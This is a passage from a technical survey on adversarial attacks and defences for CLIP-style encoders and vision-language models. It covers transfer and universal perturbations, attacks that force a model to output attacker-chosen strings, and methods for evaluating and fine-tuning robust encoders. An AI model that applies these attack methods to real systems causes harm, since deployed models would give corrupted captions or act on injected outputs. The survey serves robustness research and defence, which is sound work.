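| OpenFlamingo with CLIP | OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 79.0 | 85.5 | 69.9 | 79.9 |
| LLaVA with CLIP | OpenFlamingo | 8.3 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 75.7 |
| No attack | LLaVA | 115.5 | 98.4 | 109.9 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| OpenFlamingo with CLIP | LLaVA | 25.5 | 102.5 | 115.9 | 93.5 | 108.8 |
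| LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA | 3.1 | 105.7 | 115.5 | 95.7 | 105.3 |

Images made against OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images made against LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. Attacks lose some of their effect when transferred between models, since LLaVA scores only 3.1 on images made against LLaVA itself. Attacks aimed directly at the encoder lose less. Mei and colleagues used the patch-token attack at the same budget to lower LLaVA's score to 7.1 and OpenFlamingo's to 3.7.

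The robust columns confirm that the attacks transfer through the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues changed only the encoder in the receiving system, and the transferred images stopped working. (Some attacked scores are higher than the unattacked ones because they come from 500 images rather than the full test set, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful.) But every image in the table was made against ordinary CLIP, so the table can't show how well FARE resists an attacker who has access to it.

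### One perturbation for every image

All the attacks so far need a new computation for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ that the attacker computes once and adds to any image. The objective is the untargeted one from the previous section, averaged over a collection of images 𝒟:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)\Big].$$

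The same δ has to work on both a street scene and a plate of food, so attackers can't tailor it to the details of either image, and they usually allow a larger perturbation budget.

An early universal attack on CLIP used a patch, which replaces a small region of the image and is visible. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCLIP*, trained a generator network G to turn a fixed noise input z into the patch, and pasted it in with a mask m that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere:

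$$\tilde x = x\odot(1-m)+G(z)\odot m.$$

They argued that pushing an image's embedding away from its original position may not be enough. A photograph of a dog can move far enough for a classifier to call it a cat, while a caption about a dog is still its closest match. So they also tried to scramble which images lie near each other. With $d_{ij}$ for the cosine distance between images i and j, and $\rho_j$ for the distance from j to its nearest neighbour, they defined the probability that i is a neighbour of j as

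$$p_{i|j}=\frac{2-(d_{ij}-\rho_j)}{\sum_{k\ne j}\big(2-(d_{jk}-\rho_j)\big)},$$

and trained the generator to make these probabilities for patched images differ from those for clean ones.

Zhou and colleagues assumed gray-box access, in which the attacker has the victim's pretrained encoder but doesn't know the task or the layer trained on top of it. Their AdvCLIP patterns hardly work without that encoder. When Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested two of them on nine CLIP-style encoders in *X-Transfer Attacks*, the patterns reduced zero-shot accuracy by an average of 3.1% and 2.8%.

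### Practising on many encoders

Huang and colleagues wanted a pattern that works on encoders the attacker doesn't have. Their attack, X-Transfer, computes it on many public encoders, called surrogates, in the hope that whatever fools all of them will fool others too. With k surrogates the loss is the average

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),f_i(x)\big).$$

Averaging the losses rather than the embeddings lets them combine encoders whose embeddings have different numbers of dimensions. They assembled pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders. The smallest has four encoders of each of four types: two convolutional designs and two sizes of vision transformer. The pool of 32 adds more vision transformers, and the pool of 64 adds much larger ones.

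Computing gradients through 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer uses 4, 8 or 16 of them at a time, depending on the pool. The choice follows a method for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each encoder gets the score

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a moving average of its loss, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has used it, and n is the total over all encoders. A high $R_i$ means that the encoder still gives the perturbed images nearly the same embeddings as the originals, so the attack has more work to do on it. The second term favours encoders that have had few turns. One step then goes as follows.

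1. Draw 1,024 ImageNet images and add the current δ to each.
2. Score every encoder in the pool and take the k highest.
3. Embed the clean and perturbed images with those k encoders, compute the losses, and update $R_i$ and $n_i$.
4. Move each value of δ by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average loss, and clip it to within 12/255 of zero.

One pass over ImageNet takes about 1,250 such steps. In the pool of 16, the second term is about 1.0 once each encoder has had ten turns, which equals the highest possible cosine similarity. If the turns were equal, the term would fall to about 0.23 by the end. The attack therefore rotates almost evenly through the encoders at first and later concentrates on those that are hard to fool.

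Nearly all of X-Transfer's gain over a single surrogate came from having 16 encoders to rotate through, although Huang and colleagues call the bandit's reward the main driver of its success. In their ablation, a single surrogate gave an average success rate of 48.4% in zero-shot classification, choosing at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, and the bandit gave 69.2%. Using one encoder per step took 0.3 GPU-days, against 8.0 for all 16, with about the same success. The plain embedding loss also matters. When they used the loss from ETU, an earlier universal attack designed for CLIP, in the same procedure, the pool brought no improvement (48.2%, against 49.8% for ETU alone).

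### How much damage one pattern does

"Success rate" here means the share of the clean score that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table shows how the success rate at 12/255 changes with pool size. The zero-shot and retrieval figures are averages over nine encoders.

| Test | 1 surrogate | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, eight datasets | 48.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
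| Zero-shot classification, ImageNet only | 31.2 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Finding the caption for an image, COCO | 42.3 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| COCO captions, OpenFlamingo-3B | 34.1 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 53.3 |
| COCO captions, LLaVA-7B | 9.4 | 21.0 | 24.2 | 29.6 |
| COCO captions, MiniGPT-4 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 28.6 |
| COCO captions, BLIP2 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Questions from blind users (VizWiz), LLaVA-7B | 25.7 | 31.9 | 45.6 | 40.3 |

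More surrogates nearly always help, though on several tests going from 32 to 64 adds little. The best earlier universal attack reached 51.6% on the eight classification datasets. That average somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because it includes CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny and on which the largest pool reached 97.8%. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images "ray" when an X-Transfer pattern was added. A 32-pixel image enlarged to 224 pixels probably has too little detail to outweigh the pattern.

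Universal perturbations are much less effective against VLMs than perturbations made for each image. A universal perturbation reduced LLaVA's caption score by 29.6% at 12/255, while perturbations made for each image on LLaVA's own encoder reduced it by about 94% at 4/255.

None of the victims' weights are in the pools, so the test is black-box in the usual sense, but the pools do contain models closely related to several victims. For example, one victim is EVA02-E/14, and the pool of 64 includes EVA02-E/14-plus, which was trained on the same dataset. Some of the gain from the largest pool may come from these related models, and an encoder from a family not represented in the pool could resist the attack better than these averages suggest.

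X-Transfer also has a targeted form, which pulls every image's embedding towards a sentence the attacker chose. In tests with ten such sentences and the largest pool, zero-shot classifiers scored the attacker's sentence above every real class 80.4% of the time. LLaVA's captions were not close to the target, with an average BLEU-4 score (which measures overlap in word sequences) of 14.2 out of 100, although Huang and colleagues write that VLM responses "closely match" it. The targeted patterns did damage LLaVA's captions more than the untargeted one, removing 45.9% of the captioning score. They were also more damaging for OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4, but not for BLIP2.

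Adversarially fine-tuned encoders largely withstood the 12/255 pattern. FARE-2 lost 13.4% of its zero-shot accuracy and TeCoA-2 lost 6.6%, although they had been trained only against changes of 2/255. Both did worse against kinds of change they hadn't trained on. A universal perturbation with a penalty on its total size (the L2 norm) instead of a per-pixel limit removed 58.3% of FARE-2's accuracy and 27.0% of TeCoA-2's. A universal patch removed 96.2% and 95.8%, about as much as from ordinary encoders.

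These last two attacks had no fixed budget, only a penalty in the loss. For patches, success against ordinary encoders rose from 49.9% with the pool of 16 to 96.0% with the pool of 64, but the penalty on size was also only a third as strong with the larger pool. Part of the rise may therefore come from a larger patch. The result still matters for systems that process images of printed or pasted objects, because robustness to small changes across the whole image gave no protection against a large change in one place.

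### Perturbations made on robust encoders

X-Transfer's surrogates are all ordinary encoders, but Mei and colleagues also used robust ones. They ran VEAttack, their patch-token attack, on CLIP and on the 4/255 versions of TeCoA and FARE, then tested the resulting images on other systems. The budget was 8/255 for systems with one of these three encoders and 16/255 for the rest. The scores are again CIDEr on COCO.

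| System attacked | Budget | No attack | Made on CLIP | Made on TeCoA | Made on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 8/255 | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 8/255 | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 8/255 | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |
| OpenFlamingo with CLIP | 8/255 | 79.7 | 3.6 | 17.7 | 26.3 |
| OpenFlamingo with TeCoA | 8/255 | 66.9 | 70.7 | 20.8 | 42.7 |
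| OpenFlamingo with FARE | 8/255 | 74.1 | 78.1 | 22.6 | 36.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 16/255 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 16/255 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 96.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 16/255 | 138.5 | 131.2 | 102.7 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made on CLIP barely affect LLaVA with FARE, which still scores 100.4, while those made on FARE lower the score of LLaVA with CLIP to 38.7. Mei and colleagues compare this to a Möbius band, a strip with only one side, because a robust encoder protects the system that contains it but also helps attackers make more effective images against other systems.

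Those two numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the target changes along with the source, and FARE is the harder target whichever source is used. The last three rows are a fairer comparison because those systems contain none of the three source encoders. The robust sources did more damage than CLIP in all three, and the difference is very large for MiniGPT-4. The result was similar in a retrieval test against ALBEF, a vision-language model with its own encoder. The correct caption no longer came first for 35.4% of images when FARE was the source, compared with 16.6% when CLIP was. I expect outside replication to matter here, but the effect is consistent in Mei and colleagues' own results.

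Mei and colleagues' explanation is that an attack on an ordinary encoder can succeed by disturbing only fragile features specific to that encoder. Such disturbances don't affect a robust encoder, so an attack on one has to change the image in ways that matter to any encoder. As evidence, they tracked how far the patch tokens moved over 100 attack steps. CLIP's tokens moved furthest on images from an attack on FARE, and FARE's tokens barely moved on images from an attack on CLIP.

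This doesn't fit the caption scores well. If images made on FARE move CLIP's tokens further than images made on CLIP do, they should also hurt LLaVA with CLIP more. But LLaVA with CLIP scores 38.7 on images made on FARE and 3.7 on images made on CLIP, so the distance the tokens move is evidently not what ruins the caption.

Transfer also doesn't simply increase with robustness. FARE held up better than TeCoA when VEAttack targeted each directly, yet images made on TeCoA did more damage to all six CLIP-based systems. They even reduced the score of LLaVA with FARE to 25.1, compared with 48.6 for images made on FARE itself. An attacker with FARE's own gradients should do at least as well as one using images made on another encoder, so VEAttack must have stopped well short of the worst perturbation for FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the score of LLaVA with FARE to 40.9 with half the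 budget, using gradients from the whole system. The explanation remains plausible, but comparing the two robust encoders can't support it when the attack on FARE is this weak.

Transfer also weakens quickly as encoders become less alike. At 4/255, images made on LLaVA's exact encoder lowered its score by more than three quarters. At 16/255, four times that budget and much easier to see, images made on CLIP lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only about 5%, and images made on FARE lowered them by 33% and 27%. In the other direction, images made on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL did no real damage to LLaVA, which scored 114.5 and 119.4. Both encoders have adapted to their own language models, which Mei and colleagues suggest is the reason. All the VLMs in these transfer tests date from 2023, so it is still unknown how well a perturbation made on SigLIP 2 transfers to Qwen3-VL.

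### Whether to publish robust weights

If robust encoders make better surrogates, publishing one helps attackers as well as defenders. The added danger would be to systems whose encoders the attacker can't obtain, such as a private model or one that its developer has trained further. Withholding FARE wouldn't protect a system that contains the original CLIP, because the attacker can already download that exact encoder and do more damage with it.

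Withholding a robust encoder's weights would provide very little protection. FARE and TeCoA are already public, and fine-tuning FARE took only about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, so many attackers could train a similar encoder themselves. Defenders would lose both the encoder and the chance to test it.

A developer who adopts a public robust encoder should assume that attackers have it too, and test it with adversarial images made on that encoder and on other robust ones. At 8/255, images made on TeCoA removed three quarters of the caption score of LLaVA with FARE, while images made on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect.

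## Measuring how robust an encoder is

A successful attack proves that an encoder fails on an image, but an attack can also fail simply because it is weak. Robust accuracy, the share of images an encoder still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain under a better attack. In a useful test, the evaluator fixes the conditions in advance and then tries hard to lower robust accuracy.

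1. State the perturbation budget and what the attacker can access, which for a public encoder includes its weights. Test at the budget used in training and at a larger one.
2. Choose the datasets, draw the images at random, and fix the prompt templates (the sentences that describe the classes) or the questions for the VLM.
3. Measure clean accuracy on the same images that the attack will use.
4. Run a strong standard attack, and count an image as robust only if it survives every part of it.
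5. Run the same attack on the original, undefended encoder. If accuracy doesn't fall close to zero at 4/255, the attack is too weak to test anything else.
6. Try to break the result with more steps, other losses, images made on other robust encoders, and an attack designed around the defence.
7. Report the lowest score, the number of images and all the settings above.

Step 6 would have exposed the weak patch-token attack on FARE in the previous section, which did less damage than images made on TeCoA.

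### APGD and the difference-of-logits loss

Plain PGD needs a step size, and a tester who chooses badly will overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, removed that choice with APGD. It starts with a step size η of twice the budget and mixes each new step with some of the previous movement:

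$$u^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^k))\big),\qquad x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+0.75\,(u^{k+1}-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big).$$

At set checkpoints, the first after 22 of 100 steps, APGD counts how many steps raised the loss. If fewer than three quarters did, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size η, it halves η and returns to the best image so far. This lets the attack explore widely at first and make finer adjustments later.

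The attack's loss function also affects the result. Write $s_k$ for the score of class k. For CLIP, this is the cosine similarity divided by a temperature, which is typically 0.01 according to *ATAC* (2025). If the correct class has a cosine similarity of 0.30 and the runner-up 0.20, their scores are 30 and 20, and the runner-up's probability is only about 0.00005 times the correct one's. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks by the same factor, and rounding can turn parts of it into zeros. The attack can therefore fail merely because the model's scores are large.

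The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another. In its targeted form, for correct class y and wrong class t, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=-\frac{s_y-s_t}{s_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(s_{\pi_3}+s_{\pi_4})},$$

where π₁, π₃ and π₄ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. When it rises above zero, class t has overtaken the correct class. Schlarmann and colleagues used this form for zero-shot classification and noted that the original tests of TeCoA had used a weaker, untargeted one. The formula needs at least four classes, so they ran only the cross-entropy attack on PCAM, a medical dataset with two.

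### AutoAttack and the worst case

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign the image to one of nine wrong classes. The fourth, Square Attack, alters square blocks at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries. Because it uses no gradients, it can expose a defence that only makes gradients useless.

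Croce and Hein count the worst result for each image, because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. For n images and a set of attacks A,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a\in A}\ \mathbf 1\big[\text{image } i \text{ is still classified correctly after attack } a\big].$$

If two attacks each fool the encoder on a different half of the images, robust accuracy is zero, although the average accuracy over the attacks is 50%. Some papers report such averages. *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which introduces the AdvFLYP fine-tuning method, tested several encoders with PGD, AutoAttack and CW, which attacks the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The table gives accuracy in percent at 2/255, averaged over 14 datasets.

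| Encoder | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| TGA-ZSR | 9.31 | 10.08 | 0.02 | 6.47 |
| TeCoA | 17.89 | 18.67 | 16.57 | 17.71 |
| AdvFLYP | 19.94 | 21.27 | 19.01 | 20.07 |
| AdvFLYP, regularised | 22.02 | 22.69 | 20.35 | 21.69 |

TGA-ZSR, a method based on text-guided attention, seems to keep some robustness under PGD. Under AutoAttack it is exactly as vulnerable as the original CLIP, yet its mean score is still 6.47%. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* suggests that TGA-ZSR overfitted to the smaller budget used in training, 1/255. That can't explain why the PGD and AutoAttack results differ so much at the same budget. More likely, PGD failed to find perturbations that existed.

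For the other methods, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only one or two points more than PGD did, so PGD isn't always misleading, but nobody can tell in advance when it will be. Even a small discrepancy can change a ranking. At 4/255, regularised AdvFLYP beat the plain version under PGD (6.45% against 6.18%) but lost to it under AutoAttack (3.98% against 4.15%).

### Attacking a model that answers in text

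AutoAttack needs class scores, which a VLM writing free text doesn't provide. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore built a sequence of attacks for VLMs. Their attack on captioning uses the five human captions that come with each COCO or Flickr30k photograph.

1. Take one human caption and run 100 steps of APGD to make it less likely as the model's output. Compute in half precision (16-bit numbers), which is fast but less exact.
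2. Score the model's new caption. If CIDEr is already below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k, leave this image alone from now on.
3. Repeat with the other four captions for the images that remain.
4. For each image still above the threshold, return to the human caption whose attack did the most damage. Start from that attack's perturbation and run APGD again in single precision (32-bit numbers).

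For question answering, the attack uses the five most frequent human answers and stops only when the score is zero. The evaluation also includes targeted attacks that push the model towards answering "Maybe" or "Word".

This ensemble is stronger than the single attack it replaced, and it is also faster because its slow final step runs only on difficult images. On OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 at 4/255, the older attack, which ran entirely in single precision, lowered the COCO score to 55.6, while the ensemble lowered it to 21.7. The average running time fell from 5 hours 8 minutes to 40 minutes.

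Malik and colleagues more recently compared a single attack, APGD in half precision against one caption or answer, with an ensemble that follows the steps above. With FARE in LLaVA at 8/255, the average caption score fell from 87.56 on clean images to 38.98 under the single attack, nearly half the clean score, and to 13.03 under the ensemble, about 15% of it. Reporting only the single attack would therefore overstate the model's robustness.

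Step 5 of the test procedure matters because a single attack can overstate robustness. LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder kept 26.3% accuracy on VQAv2 under the single attack but fell to zero under the ensemble at the same budget. So a defence that scores 26% under the single attack may have no real robustness.

The weaker test also made a simple defence look more effective than it was. Earlier researchers, using single APGD, had reported that changes to the text prompt, such as a warning that the image might be adversarial, made ordinary VLMs more robust. Malik and colleagues used the ensemble and found only marginal gains.

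Running an attack for too few steps can be just as misleading, especially when the attacker wants one exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA with the original CLIP output six chosen strings, each on 25 images. At a budget of 2/255, the attack succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in all of them with 10,000. For one string, a call to an email program, successes rose from 7 out of 25 to all 25. At 4/255, every attack succeeded with 500 steps. Attacks therefore need the most steps at small budgets, where defences look best.

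### Attacking the defence as well as the encoder

An adaptive attack, which includes the defence in its computation, matters most for testing defences that process the image before it is encoded. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which adds computed noise to each incoming image, reports an average gain of 52.41 points over CLIP under ten-step PGD at 1/255. In that test, the attacker knows the encoder's weights and gradients but doesn't know that the defence exists. The result is useful to an operator who can keep the defence secret, but it is little evidence of robustness against an attacker who has read the paper. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack wouldn't fix this if the attack still left out the defence.

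If the defence is a fixed, differentiable operation, the attacker can simply compute gradients through it. A random defence is harder, because a perturbation that works with one draw of the noise may fail with the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that works on average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)),y)\big]\ \approx\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}L\big(f(t_j(x+\delta)),y\big),$$

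where T is the set of random changes that the defence may apply and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are samples from it. Each attack step draws new samples, averages their gradients and makes one update. The cost rises by a factor of m, and with too small an m the random part of the gradient can still lead the attack astray.

Malik and colleagues added EOT to their ensemble to test random noise as a defence for ordinary VLMs. The defence still helped substantially when their attack covered the full range of noise it used, but they say the gains don't extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers. A claim of robustness "under EOT" should state the number of samples and steps, because a weak EOT attack, like any weak attack, makes a defence look more robust than it is.

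### Why published numbers rarely compare

Research groups test with perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, and several encoders can share one method's name. The table gives the average zero-shot accuracy, in percent, of four encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues trained with the FARE method and tested on datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | Budget in training | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
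|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 48.6 | 33.7 | 21.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 60.5 | 20.1 | 2.9 |

FARE's reported results at 2/255 therefore range from 20% to 46%, even though one research group did all the training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports 3.4% for FARE at the same budget. It also used ViT-B/32, but with a different set of datasets and the full AutoAttack instead of its first two parts. We can't tell from these figures how much each difference contributed.

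Robustness scores also depend on the training recipe. The original TeCoA ViT-B/32 was fine-tuned on ImageNet for ten epochs (passes through the data) with two attack steps per image, and Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it for two epochs with ten steps. Accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2%, while the average on other datasets stayed at 38.2%. Other groups fine-tune on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes instead of 1,000 and much smaller images. Encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet have an advantage over encoders fine-tuned on TinyImageNet when both are tested on ImageNet.

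Prompt templates can also shift a score. Schlarmann and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of several sentences per class, whereas *Finetune Like You Pretrain* lists a single sentence for each of its ImageNet variants, such as "This is a sketch of a" followed by the class name. Image size affects the attack more directly because it determines how many values the attacker can change. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at their original 32 × 32 pixels, which contain 3,072 values. At 224 × 224, the attacker could change 150,528 values under the same budget.

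Similar problems affect VLMs. For LLaVA with FARE-4 on COCO at 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues report a score of 40.9 and Malik and colleagues report 67.2. The higher score comes from the single attack and from a version of FARE retrained at 336 pixels instead of 224, so it isn't evidence of progress. The only safe way to compare two encoders is to download both and run the same test on them.

### How many images are enough

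Attacks on VLMs are slow, so researchers often test 500 images. If a fraction p of n independently drawn images survives, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.43\times0.57}{500}}\approx0.022$$

for an accuracy of 43%. That is 2.2 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 38.7% to 47.3%. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

Two encoders tested on separate samples of this size would have to differ by about six points before the difference was clearly more than chance. Testing both on the same images helps, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose only the first encoder withstands the attack on 35 images, and only the second does on 25. The difference is 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, compared with 3.1 for separate samples. CIDEr isn't a percentage, so estimating its standard error requires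 repeatedly resampling the images and recomputing the score.

An attack that fails in every trial may still have a nonzero success rate. Schlarmann and colleagues' exact-output attacks failed in all 150 trials on each robust encoder at 2/255. If the true success rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success is $(1-q)^{150}$. This stays above 5% for q up to about 2%, so the attack could still work on one photograph in fifty. Each string had only 25 trials, for which the corresponding limit is about 11%.

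More images reduce only this random error. If the attack is weak, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Estimating robustness without an attack

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplementing attacks with Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), a measurement that takes much less compute. SGA is based on the hypothesis that a robust model is most sensitive to pixels along the visible structure of an image, whereas a fragile model's sensitivity is scattered.

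1. Give the model an unlabelled photograph and treat its own answer as correct.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel and reduce it to signs (positive, negative or zero).
3. Smooth this map and the photograph, find the edges in each, and keep only the strongest.
4. Score how well the two sets of edges match. One option is the Dice score, $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, which is 1 when the edge maps A and B coincide and 0 when they don't overlap.

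SGA ranks models but doesn't predict their robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested it on 38 models, using ten photographs at a time, and checked how often it put a pair of models in the same order as an attack did. It agreed with the attack in 83.7% of comparisons on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 74.3% for the best existing estimator. When they shuffled the positions of the gradient values, agreement dropped to 62.1%, which supports the idea that the spatial pattern carries the information about robustness. Ranking five VLMs with SGA took under two minutes, while AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours for one large classifier.

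The evidence is weaker for CLIP-style encoders and VLMs. On seven CLIP-style encoders, SGA's agreement with the reference order of robustness was 80.1% using photographs of faces and 76.9% using photographs of places. An older estimator reached 78.0% on the faces. On five VLMs, SGA's agreement was 76.2% for faces and 69.9% for places. The reference order for the VLMs came from a weak attack, a single run of 50-step PGD at 8/255, which left LLaVA with the original CLIP at 57.6% accuracy on questions that all five models had answered correctly. The two most robust VLMs scored 91.1% and 89.5% on 686 questions, a difference that sampling error could produce, so agreement with this order is poor evidence that SGA can rank VLMs by robustness.

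Wang and colleagues recommend using SGA to decide which models to attack first, but say it can't replace the attacks. PGD ranked TeCoA-4 as the most robust of the seven CLIP-style encoders, while SGA usually ranked it fifth. Moving only TeCoA-4 to fifth place in the reference order would raise agreement on the face photographs from 80.1% to 97.0%. Either SGA underestimates TeCoA-4's robustness or 50-step PGD overestimates it, and running AutoAttack on all seven encoders would help show which.

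## Supervised adversarial fine-tuning with class names

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng et al., 2022) introduced the first published method for making CLIP's image encoder robust. The method perturbs labelled images, then trains the encoder to match each perturbed image to the sentence for its correct class. Its loss is called TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Most later methods add terms to this loss or use TeCoA as a baseline.

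### How TeCoA trains the encoder

Ordinary adversarial training would add a new output layer to the encoder and train both to classify the training images. Nothing in this training keeps the image embeddings close to the matching text embeddings, so the encoder can lose its zero-shot ability. The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) credits TeCoA with recognising this problem. TeCoA uses the frozen text encoder's vectors for the class names as the classifier instead of adding an output layer.

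1. Write one sentence per class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and embed all K sentences once.
2. Perturb each training image with PGD, within the budget, to make the correct sentence match less well than the others.
3. Update the image encoder so that the correct sentence matches the perturbed image best.

With $s_k(z)=\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/\tau$ for the score of class k on the perturbed image z, where τ is the temperature, the objective is

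$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z,y_i),\qquad L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z,y)=-\log\frac{e^{s_y(z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(z)}}.$$

This loss is the half of CLIP's original loss that matches images to captions, with a fixed list of class sentences replacing the captions in each batch.

Mao and colleagues' original method fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with a small perturbation limit of 1/255 and only two PGD steps per image. They reported that average robust accuracy on ImageNet and 15 other datasets was more than 31 points higher than CLIP's. They also tried freezing the encoder and training a visual prompt, a small set of learned values added to the input. Using the text embeddings in training improved the results of fine-tuning but worsened those of the visual prompt.

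TeCoA's loss can produce encoders that are robust to stronger attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues used it to train a ViT-L/14 at a perturbation budget of 2/255, then attacked it at the same budget with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. Under attack, the encoder averaged 43.6% accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses their improved training recipe for all its TeCoA baselines. A paper that reports a large gain over TeCoA may have used the older, weaker recipe for its baseline.

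### A fixed list of classes and an embedding of any length

Schlarmann and colleagues identified two faults in TeCoA's loss. One is that the loss uses only the class names in the training set, so training can distort how the encoder relates images to any other text. For example, TinyImageNet, a common training set, has 200 classes, while CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so at least 312 independent directions are at right angles to all 200 text vectors. If training moves an image's embedding in one of those directions, all 200 cosine similarities shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. But the text vector for a new class may point partly in that direction, so the new class's ranking can change.

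This is less of a problem with ImageNet's thousand classes, but the loss still trains the encoder only to tell those classes apart. Schlarmann and colleagues' TeCoA-2 raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, but its average on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%.

The other fault is that cosine similarity ignores the length of the embedding. Suppose the text vectors for two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image's embedding is (3, 4) under the original encoder and (0.3, 0.4) under the fine-tuned one. The cosine similarities are 0.6 and 0.8 under both encoders, so the zero-shot classifier gives the same answer and TeCoA's loss doesn't change.

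A VLM uses the embedding without normalising its length. Suppose one unit of its projection layer adds the embedding's two numbers, subtracts 5 and replaces negative results with zero. It outputs 2 for (3, 4) and 0 for (0.3, 0.4), so the language model receives a different signal even though the classifier's output is the same for both. The loss permits this change in length, but a given training run may change lengths much less. TeCoA's loss constrains the patch tokens even less than the summary vector, because it depends on them only through their effect on the class token.

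Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the VLM's projection layer could fix the length problem, but they see no easy solution to the fixed list of classes. Their own method, FARE, replaces the loss. Other researchers kept the class names and added loss terms that keep the encoder close to its original behaviour. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts such methods by whether they preserve the original model's features, its predictions or both.

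### Guidance from the original model

PMG-AFT, short for pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning, preserves predictions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keep a frozen copy of the original image encoder beside the one they train. Write p(x) for the class probabilities from the encoder in training and $p_0(x)$ for those from the frozen copy. For a clean image x and its perturbed version z, the loss is

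$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z,y)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

The middle term keeps the encoder's predictions close to the original model's, and the last term makes the encoder's predictions on the perturbed image match its predictions on the clean one. The text encoder is frozen too.

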